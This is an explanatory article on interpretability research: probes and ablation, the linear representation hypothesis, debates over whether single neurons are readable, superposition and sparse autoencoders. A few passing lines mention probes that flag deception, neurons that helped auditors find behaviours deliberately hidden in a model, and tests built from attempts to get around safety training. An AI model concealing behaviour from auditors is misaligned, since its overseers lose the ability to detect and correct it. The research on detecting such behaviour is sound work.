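# The Limits of Interpretability: Finding Out What Concepts Neural Networks Represent

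## What it means for a network to represent a concept

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. An automatic training procedure adjusts these until the program does its task well. Interpretability is the study of what such networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs. Much of the field is a search for concepts, which are properties of the input or the task that a person can state in words or show by examples, such as "is French" or "is a dog". Researchers can record every number inside a network while it runs, but they usually can't tell from those numbers which concepts the network uses. They disagree about how much of this problem better methods can solve.

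### From text to activations

Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each one, perhaps 64 in a toy model and thousands in a large one. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so the list for "it" can receive information from the list for "dog" several words earlier. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately.

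Neither part overwrites the list. Each computes an update and adds it on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the result after layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting list and the other terms are the updates from each layer so far. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

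Neurons are the hidden units inside the layers, and in a transformer the term usually means those in the MLPs. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and applies a simple nonlinear function to it (in the original transformer, any negative result becomes zero). The result is a single number, called the neuron's activation on that input. "Activation" can also mean the whole list of numbers that a layer produces.

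Training sets all the weights in these sums. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how the parameters start out random, the model guesses the next word of a text, and a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right answer slightly more likely. The guess and adjustment are repeated trillions of times. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Training reduces the loss, which measures only how far the predictions are from the actual text. The loss contains no term for nouns or dogs, and two networks that predict equally well get the same loss however differently they work inside.

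The mechanisms a network learns can surprise the people who trained it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock face. It used a method built on Fourier transforms, rather than adding and carrying as a person would, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect. The same training can also lead to different mechanisms. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny two-layer models to close nested brackets in the right order. Most runs did the matching in the second layer, but one run, which differed only in its random starting point, did it in the first layer and was about as accurate.

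### Decodable, used and nameable

The sentence "this network represents dogs" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the concept is decodable, meaning that someone could tell from the activations whether the input contains a dog. It can mean that the network uses the concept, so its output would change if the information were removed. Or it can mean that the concept is nameable, that is, "dog" is the right word for whatever the network is tracking. People often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for another, which causes a good deal of confusion in the field.

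The standard tool for decoding is the probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to detect a concept that researchers have chosen in advance. A linear probe learns a direction, a fixed list of weights, one for each number in the activation. The probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products, and the total measures how strongly the concept is present. To find out whether the network uses the concept, researchers intervene. In ablation, they switch off part of the network to see what changes. In steering, they add a direction to the activations to change what the network does.

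A toy case shows how a probe can detect a concept that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network classifies product reviews, some in French and some in English, as praise or complaints. One of its layers has just two neurons. The rest of the network subtracts the second neuron's activation from the first's and classifies the review as praise if the result is above zero.

| Review | Activation | Probe for French (sum) | Verdict (difference) | Activation after ablation | Verdict after ablation |
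|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French praise | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | (1, −1) | 2 |
| French complaint | (0, 2) | 2 | −2 | (−1, 1) | −2 |
| English praise | (0, −2) | −2 | 2 | (1, −1) | 2 |
| English complaint | (−2, 0) | −2 | −2 | (−1, 1) | −2 |

Neither neuron alone is enough to identify the language. The first, for example, outputs 0 for both a French complaint and English praise. But the sum of the two outputs is 2 for every French review and −2 for every English one, so a probe with the direction $w = (1, 1)$ always identifies the language correctly.

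Now ablate that direction. The usual way is to subtract from each activation the part that lies along $w$:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

For the French praise, $h \cdot w$ and $\lVert w \rVert^2$ are both 2, so the formula subtracts (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1). After the same operation on all four reviews, the probe outputs 0 for each one, and nobody could recover the language from this layer. The verdicts do not change. If the researchers had ablated the direction (1, −1) instead, every verdict would have become 0.

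Steering leads to the same conclusion. Adding 2 × (1, 1) to the English complaint's activation gives (0, 2), the activation of a French complaint, and the verdict is still "complaint". Adding 2 × (1, −1) instead gives (0, −2), which changes the verdict to "praise".

A network may carry information it doesn't need because that information is left over from earlier processing or comes along with something useful. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks trained on sentences encode linguistic properties even when their main task doesn't require them. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed the remedy used in the toy case, which is to remove the property, run the rest of the network and measure the change in behaviour.

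### What real networks add to the toy case

The bracket models of Sharma and colleagues come close to the toy case. A model that reads "( [ {" has to identify which bracket opened last. It could also track depth, the number of brackets still open, and a linear probe did recover depth from the residual stream, though only moderately well (a correlation of 0.67 with the true value). On harder versions of the task, ablating the depth direction did not reduce accuracy. The models did need one attention link, from each closing bracket to the opener it had to match. Blocking that link removed nearly all accuracy on far-apart pairs (a drop of 0.967), while blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014. That link is the core of a circuit, a small set of connected units that accounts for one behaviour.

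The bracket models may still use what the probes found. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions inside the attention computation rather than from the residual stream, attention to the correct opener fell by 0.78 to 0.89, on a scale where 1 is all of the attention. A finding of "not used" therefore applies only to the place in the network and the method of removal that were tested. Barez and colleagues caution more generally that unchanged behaviour after an ablation doesn't prove the information was unused, because the network may hold a second copy of it or reach the same output by another path. Researchers have also seen other parts of a model take over the work of a part they had switched off, which Quanta Magazine describes as "emergent self-repair". The toy case allows a firm conclusion only because all of its weights can be inspected.

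A model can also use information that probes recover poorly. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied an image model that counts shapes. They used activation patching, copying the activation for one shape in a two-shape picture to the same position in a one-shape picture. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, although probes recovered the count poorly from those activations. In the final layers, probes were more than 90% accurate, but patching changed nothing. A researcher who used only probes to find the layers where these activations affect the answer would have chosen the wrong ones.

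Whether a large model uses the information a probe detects is often a matter of degree. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, one of Google's open models, into smaller components using a sparse autoencoder, a tool for separating concepts that share the same neurons. Ablating components that mattered both to the probe and to the model's own answer flipped up to 27% of outputs. Ablating an equally large set that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and ablating a random set flipped 1%. The probe relied on some information that the model used to answer and a lot that it barely used.

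Ablation also cannot settle how to name what a network represents. For example, a neuron in a network that classifies scenes may respond to images of aeroplanes. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, points out that the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars where people see a plane. The images that activate the neuron fit both descriptions, and so would the result of switching it off. Some of what a network tracks may have no name. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description, and they note that researchers have hardly begun to study concepts without one.

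### The idea that concepts are directions

Probes, ablation by subtraction and steering all treat a concept as a direction. The assumption behind them is the linear representation hypothesis, under which an activation is approximately a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept on the input at hand:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, \phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $\alpha_i(x)$ is how strongly the concept is present in input $x$. In the toy network, French praise is 1 × (1, 1) plus 1 × (1, −1), which is one unit of "French" plus one unit of "praise". If the directions all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the dot product of the activation with $\phi_i$ is exactly $\alpha_i$. If they overlap, the result for one concept also includes a little of the others. This matters when a network stores more concepts than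 it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

Chris Olah argues in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the important part of the linear representation hypothesis is that concepts combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. On that reading, a single concept could take up several dimensions and still count as linear.

Researchers separate a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent some concepts as directions, from a strong one, that they represent all concepts this way. Sharkey and colleagues count the success of probes and steering as support for the weak version and report that studies have shown the strong one to be false for some models. Even the weak version implies that researchers can use a direction both to read a concept and to change it. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested both uses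 on category relations in four language models. The relations were readable in all four, but in one, Qwen3 14B, the directions had only a weak effect on which words the model produced.

### When the method fails and when the model fails

A method for finding a network's concepts can miss a concept the network has or give it the wrong name. A probe can find only what its maker thought to look for. Methods that start from the network and label what they find can produce unreliable labels. Sharkey and colleagues describe a study of the language model BERT in which people interpreted the same directions in the model's activation space very differently, depending on which collection of texts supplied the examples.

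The other possibility is that the method reads the network correctly, but the network's concept is only good enough for familiar cases. For example, image models have learned to recognise fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* includes the possibility of this general kind of error in the definition of representation. On this account, an activation represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the activation could in principle be wrong. For instance, a model that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical might have taken "waltzes" for a verb. *Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes the requirement that an activation could be wrong, arguing that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself.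 It also objects to tying representation to a single task.

Unfamiliar inputs help to tell the two failures apart. A researcher could show the image model a fish under water, with no hands in sight. If the model no longer recognises the fish, its concept is at fault. If the model still recognises the fish but the probe doesn't detect it, the probe is at fault. The probe failed in this way in the bracket experiments. On strings much longer than those used to fit it, its correlation with true depth fell from 0.67 to 0.18, while the models still closed at least 99.4% of far-apart pairs correctly.

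### Four views and five questions

Researchers who accept all these distinctions still disagree about how many of a network's concepts people can recover. They hold roughly four positions.

- Concepts can be read from single neurons: enough neurons respond to one recognisable thing that studying them one at a time reveals much of what a network has learned.
- Concepts are mixed together and must be separated: networks spread each concept over many neurons and each neuron over many concepts, so a further tool has to pull them apart before anyone can read them.
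- Partial readings are enough: nobody needs the full list of concepts, because a probe or a steering direction for one of them can do a particular job, such as flagging deception.
- Capable networks stay opaque: the more a network can do, the more of its working lies beyond any description that people could follow and check.

Researchers disagree on five questions. Does a network have one correct set of concepts that different methods should find? Do the concepts that researchers find predict and control what the network does, including on inputs nobody has tried? Does a high test score show that a model has sound concepts? Are larger networks harder to interpret, and if so, for whom, with which tools and for what purpose? Do more capable language models do more of their reasoning without writing it down?

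## The view that concepts can be read from single neurons

The idea that single neurons represent recognisable concepts is older than the other three views. Neurons are parts of the network itself, so someone who could read them wouldn't have to choose concepts in advance, as a probe requires, or train a second network that might misdescribe the first. Early studies of image networks found many neurons that matched recognisable things, but most of the field gave up on neurons between about 2020 and 2023. In 2026 several groups argued that it had given up too soon, and they presented much better evidence than the view had before.

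### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The best-known problem case is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014. The neuron responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic because they respond to several apparently unrelated things. In InceptionV1's last layer, almost every neuron seemed to respond to a mixture of things that nobody could make sense of.

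Another case suggested a reason for the mixing. In 2019 Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata, both at OpenAI, found a car detector that seemed to feed into a set of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. This became the original example of superposition in a real network. On that account, a network that runs out of neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones because they rarely interfere with each other (small networks built to test the idea do this). Many combinations would work about equally well, so learning that cats and cars share a neuron would tell us almost nothing about how the network handles either.

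Neurons in language models seemed no easier to interpret. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. Anthropic researchers rated how well a person could interpret the neurons of a small one-layer model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used GPT-4 to describe each neuron in the older model GPT-2, based on passages that activated it. GPT-4 then tried to predict the neuron's activations from the description alone, and the researchers compared its predictions with the real activations. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

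Many researchers still start from the view that single neurons often represent more than one concept. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes polysemantic neurons as widespread in language models and a basic obstacle to interpreting them. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), from Anthropic, assumes that each neuron contributes to several features, and to different ones in different contexts.

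### Cammarata's rereading

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools. In his essay, which he calls a working hypothesis, he takes back much of what he used to believe, including his reading of both InceptionV1 examples. According to an MIT Technology Review report summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to cats and cars. The choice between "cat or car" and "V shape" resembles the earlier one between "aeroplane" and "shiny tube", and researchers could test it. If Cammarata is right, the neuron should respond to the same V on other objects and ignore cats and cars seen from angles that hide the V.

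Cammarata says that in the example of the car and the dogs, no later neuron reads the combination in which the car was supposedly hidden. He now sees the example as ordinary generalisation, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure for hiding a concept this way. He blames the unreadable last layer on flaws in the network's design and on weak tools. He has trained versions with newer design features at many sizes, and reports that they are readable throughout.

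Some neurons do respond to several things. Cammarata explains most of these by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and, during training, adds others close to what it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then added "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic, but each step makes sense given the one before.

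A patient person can find a chain of associations between almost any two things, so this explanation needs a test it could fail, and training provides one. If networks pack concepts arbitrarily, an unrelated concept could appear in a neuron at any time, whereas recursive generalization implies that new patterns should appear in order, each next to an earlier one. Cammarata says he has seen this order wherever he has watched neurons develop. He also retrained the original InceptionV1, picked the least legible neurons he could find, and saw them expand to adjacent patterns. These are one researcher's observations, and he chose which neurons to follow.

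### What the audit counted

The essay's most quoted number comes from an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. Like most recent language models, it uses gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums together:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \text{update to the residual stream} = a\,w$$

Here $x$ is the rescaled residual stream, $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's two lists of input weights, and $w$ is its list of output weights. SiLU is a smooth function that returns roughly its input when the input is well above zero and roughly zero when it is well below. The first factor therefore works as a gate. While the gate is open, the second factor can be positive or negative, so the neuron can add a positive multiple of either $w$ or $-w$. Cammarata calls each sign a pole and counts the two separately.

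He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand roughly 2 to 4%. He reports similar results for much larger models, such as Kimi K3.

The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different tests, run on different models with different tools, so the change between them doesn't measure how much cleaner networks have become or how much the tools have improved. The OpenAI project tested whether a description could predict a neuron's activations. The audit tested whether a neuron's activations fit one main function, which is an easier standard to meet.

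The audit also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this, and gives the example of a neuron for the *Titanic* which also activates more weakly for sea voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. An auditor could count this as one job with offshoots or as three jobs, depending on where they draw the line and how far into the weak activations they look. An automated tool had also listed unrelated jobs for this neuron. Inspection showed that the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool had missed because it used only the preceding text.

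Cammarata thinks it matters little where the line is drawn, and that the important question is why things share a neuron. That is a fair answer in his dispute with superposition, which is about whether the things that share a neuron are related or arbitrary. It's less helpful to someone who wants to rely on the label. A person who used the "diy" neuron to find texts about home repairs would also get texts that merely contain the letters "iy", even if the neuron came to respond to both for a sensible reason.

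### Goodfire's tests of single neurons

In November 2026, a Goodfire team that included Cammarata published more controlled tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to just a few of them.

To find out how many activations the model needs, the team first set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on every pass, and the loss rose by 2.9%. This suggests that the model relies mainly on a small minority of these neurons for any one token. It doesn't mean that most neurons are useless, because the silenced neurons differed from token to token. A neuron has most of its influence on later layers when its activation is among its own highest 3% or lowest 3%.

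Tigges and colleagues then looked at how many different roles these strong activations play. They traced which earlier neurons drove a given neuron and which later neurons used its output, and they clustered the resulting small circuits into "modes". Two passages on quite different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Grouping by role is a sensible way to handle the "one thing" problem, but it doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to decide how similar two circuits must be to count as one mode. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

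In the last stage, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, which the team tested in three ways:

- Detection: a judge model read the description and had to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text. It was right 95% of the time.
- Simulation: the judge predicted the neuron's activation token by token, in the range where activations are strong. The team switched the neuron off and put the predicted activations in its place, which recovered 73% of the damage that could be restored.
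- Synthesis: from the description, a model wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The second and third tests are more demanding. A loose description can pass when the contrast is random text. If a neuron responded only to tennis and its description was "sport", the judge would still get nearly every case right, because few random passages are about sport. Passages about football would expose the mistake. A high simulation score is harder to get by luck, but the score is a percentage of the damage that can be restored, not of the total damage. If switching off a neuron did 100 units of damage, of which at most 80 could be restored, a score of 73% would mean the description recovered about 58 units.

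*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a LessWrong post by the group inneratom-ai (2026), criticizes Goodfire for leaving some active neurons out of its count. Goodfire's procedure kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, but it also kept every neuron in a shared expert that processes every token. If the shared expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%. When the group ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss. That is still a small minority, so the basic finding holds, although models without a router need more (between 21.5% and 37.9% in the Gemma 3 family).

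inneratom-ai's point about routers could matter more. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the experts' neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. When the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. So in those models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity comes from sorting the tokens before measuring it. The group hasn't yet run this check on the model that Goodfire used, and warns that the result could differ because that model's choice of expert depends less on what the token is.

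How well a neuron can be described may also depend on the text used to test it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a LessWrong user called testingthewaters argues that people want interpretability mainly for surprises, such as harmful behaviour that nobody has seen yet. Good descriptions of neurons on ordinary text are weak evidence about such cases. Better tests, according to the post, would use patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, developers' system prompts, and attempts to get around a model's safety training. The choice of text also matters for the BERT study described earlier, because a 2.9% rise in average loss is compatible with much larger damage on a rare kind of input.

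### Circuits of one or two hundred neurons

Even perfect descriptions of every neuron would be of little use if a person had to follow hundreds of thousands of neurons to explain one behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) put the number needed in the hundreds for a simple task. They work at Stanford and at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, and their main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about 459,000 neurons.

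The task was to make verbs agree with their subjects. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The score $m$ is the gap between the model's raw scores for the right verb and the wrong one. Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each neuron affects $m$, kept the most influential ones as the circuit, and fixed every other MLP neuron at its average activation. On 40 new pairs, they then measured how much of the score was left:

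$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

$M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit working normally, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron fixed at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. They also did the reverse, fixing the circuit and leaving the rest alone, which should bring the same fraction down to 0. About 200 neurons were nearly perfect on both tests, and around 100 were enough to control the model's choice of verb. (The attention layers kept working normally, so the neurons aren't the whole mechanism. A neuron that matters at two positions in the sentence counts twice.)

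Earlier studies had found that circuits built from neurons were much larger than those built from sparse autoencoders. According to Arora and colleagues, these studies had measured in the wrong place. They used the MLP's outputs, which come after the down-projection, a step that multiplies each neuron's activation by its output weights and adds up the results. Suppose only one neuron is active, with an activation of 3 and output weights of (1, −2, 1, 2). Before the down-projection, one number is enough to describe the MLP's activity. Afterwards, the output is (3, −6, 3, 6), so it takes four. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output has 4,096 numbers, and each also includes whatever the other active neurons added. Circuits built from activations before the down-projection were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from outputs.

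Arora and colleagues suggest why an MLP's activations should be a better place to look for concepts than its output. The MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align the computation with individual neurons. Researchers call a set of coordinates favoured in this way a privileged basis. The design does not favour any particular coordinate of the output in this way.

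The change of place closed most of the gap between neurons and sparse autoencoders, and a better estimate of influence closed the rest. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves an activation in small steps from its value in one sentence to its value in the other and adds up the effects, but its results can be noisy in deep networks. Its replacement, RelP, treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed for a given input, so one backward pass estimates every neuron's influence. With RelP, the neuron circuits were as small and as faithful as those from sparse autoencoders. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the result.

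Subject-verb agreement is among the simplest language tasks. Arora and colleagues also tested a harder one, asking the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Their method found 257 influential neurons. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model answered with the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, turning a single "say a capital" neuron up or down could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

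These interventions are good evidence that the model uses the neurons in roughly the way their names suggest. They are weaker evidence that the circuit as a whole is readable, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly for their clear descriptions and left out 234 others. The descriptions came from a database built for *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), in which a language model described every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One neuron in the "say Austin" group is described as "words ending in 'un'", which doesn't suggest its role in this circuit.

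### What a neuron adds to the stream

Descriptions of this kind are based on what activates a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what neurons contribute. Their work, done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, also addressed three standard objections to using neurons as the basis for interpretability.

One objection is that neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap's best example of why this might not matter is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that is active both when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel, the Gospel of John. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", though the automated description of its inputs doesn't mention the name. In the cases they sampled,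 a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

The formula for gated neurons helps to explain how this can happen. A neuron's output weights $w$ are fixed, so whatever activates it, it can only add some multiple of the same list of numbers to the stream. Very different inputs can therefore produce the same output. Still, the 1% figure addresses a narrower question than the original objection. Someone who sees that the "John" neuron is active knows which word is coming, but not whether the model is processing text about scripture or computer security. The same addition may also have different effects depending on what else is in the stream, which is why Turner and colleagues say that a neuron's contribution depends on context.

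The second objection is that a model represents the same concept differently from layer to layer, which would make it hard to compare neurons in different layers. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. The third objection is that facts are distributed over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree, since they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons mostly stood for things related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalled it.

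Even if neurons are this orderly, superposition may occur elsewhere in the model. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) proposes that a typical well-trained transformer compresses concepts into overlapping directions in the residual stream, but not in its MLP neurons. First, superposition in both places would create too much noise. Second, the residual stream needs compression much more than the MLPs do. Third, the work of correcting the errors that overlap causes would probably outweigh the benefit. Fourth, a method that Goodfire developed for splitting a model's weights into components finds fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons, so the MLPs have enough neurons without superposition.

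The sizes of real models fit Linsefors's second reason. In Llama 3.1 8B, the stream has 4,096 numbers per token, while each of the 32 layers has 14,336 neurons that write to it. Her fourth reason depends on a count of components, and the method behind that count could have missed some or merged them. She limits her claim to networks at or near full capacity, since a network with spare capacity wouldn't need superposition anywhere.

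### How much of a network this would explain

MIT Technology Review also collected sceptical reactions to Cammarata's essay, which *Media Monitor* summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical research on explaining neural networks, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

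Potts's description fits the essay better than it fits the papers that followed in November, which report experiments that could have contradicted their claims. Hilton's objection is harder to answer, because his number and Cammarata's can both be right. We could know the main function of nine in ten neurons without knowing how the neurons work together. When Arora and colleagues mapped the connections among the top 1,000 neurons in the verb task, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 80%. They accept that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

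If Linsefors is right that superposition happens in the stream, the connections will also be harder to read than the neurons. Turner and colleagues explain that even a perfect set of features would have to communicate through the stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so two features that are never active together can appear strongly connected in the weights. They call the useless or harmful connections interference weights, and anyone who wants to read a network's weights like a program has to distinguish them from the real connections.

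Neurons can be useful even while this problem remains unsolved. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model.

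Goodfire has a commercial interest in the claim that networks are readable. The Japanese company Rakuten uses its interpretability work to detect private data in a live product, according to the podcast Latent Space. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest is a reason to give extra weight to work done elsewhere, though it doesn't make the results wrong. The studies from Transluce and the Anthropic fellows support the claims that small sets of neurons can control a behaviour and that neurons rarely contribute two unrelated things at once. Neither tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main job, but inneratom-ai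 have announced a labelling study that will test it.

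## The view that concepts are mixed together and must be separated

The second view starts with the residual stream, where even Linsefors expects superposition. Its supporters think most of the concepts there are orderly and only look messy because they overlap.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

Suppose a layer outputs only two numbers but has to carry three concepts, A, B and C. A plane has room for just two directions at right angles, so the three have to overlap, and the most even arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart:

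$$w_A = (1, 0), \qquad w_B = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad w_C = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. The next layer reads a concept by taking the dot product of the activation with that concept's direction. It then applies a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

| Concepts present | Activation | Readings for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
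|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is present, the overlap produces two false readings of −0.5, and the ReLU removes both. When A and B are present, the reading for each is 0.5, half its true strength. When all three are present, they cancel out, and the activation is the same as if none were present.

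So the trick works only when few concepts are active at once. If A, B and C each appear on 1% of inputs, independently of one another, two or more appear together on only about 0.03% of inputs. A network that dropped C to avoid interference with A and B would miss C on the full 1%. In 2022, Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* trained small networks on problems like this. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), the networks represented more concepts than they had dimensions when the concepts were rare enough.

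How much a layer can hold depends on how someone reads it. Shi and colleagues give the example of two concepts that share a single number. As the concepts become rarer, a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, but any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each concept's variation unexplained. More sophisticated methods can do better still. In the second row of the table, searching for the smallest set of positive strengths that adds up to (0.5, 0.87) gives the correct answer, 1, 1, 0, but no method can recover the correct strengths in the third row.

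Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so they can contain a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. Any two of these directions overlap only slightly, but the overlaps add up when many concepts are active together.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

A polysemantic neuron is something people observe, and superposition is one explanation for it, but researchers often use "polysemantic" and "superposition" as if they meant the same thing. The two-neuron network that sorted French and English reviews has polysemantic neurons without superposition. Both neurons respond to language and to praise, but the network has two dimensions for its two concepts, and the concepts' directions are at right angles. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates the concepts completely. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by whether the concepts' directions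 overlap, not by what single neurons do.

A neuron can also look mixed because of the arithmetic it takes part in. One way to multiply $x$ by $y$ is to compute $(x+y)^2/4 - (x-y)^2/4$. A network that does this has neurons that respond when either number is large, so they look mixed to anyone who expects one neuron for $x$ and one for $y$. A neuron may also look mixed because it tracks a single concept that the observer doesn't know. Someone who had never heard of entropy might see a neuron respond to heat and to the mixing of two gases, and conclude that it represented two unrelated concepts. Cammarata's recursive generalization is another possible explanation for why a neuron looks mixed.

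If the concepts are merely rotated relative to the neurons, researchers can separate them by choosing a new set of axes. If there are more concepts than dimensions, no set of axes can give each concept its own, so researchers need a tool that learns more directions than there are dimensions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a list. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and save the activations from one layer. They then train a second, much simpler network to turn each activation into a few active entries, called latents, and to rebuild the activation from those:

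$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Here $h$ is the activation and $b$ is a learned offset. The encoder $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ has one row of weights for each latent, and there are usually many times more latents than numbers in $h$. TopK keeps the $k$ largest results, perhaps 32 of them, and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining strength $z_i$ by that latent's direction $d_i$ and adds up the products. *Methodological disaster zone* explains that each decoder direction is a candidate for a concept that the network stores.

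Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the squared error $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$ small. An alternative design replaces TopK with a ReLU and encourages sparsity through a penalty, known as L1:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. The penalty also pulls every strength towards zero, including the correct ones. TopK avoids this problem. In both designs, the encoder is one linear map followed by a simple cut-off, much like the ReLU reader in the toy example. It can therefore make the same kind of mistake when overlapping concepts appear together.

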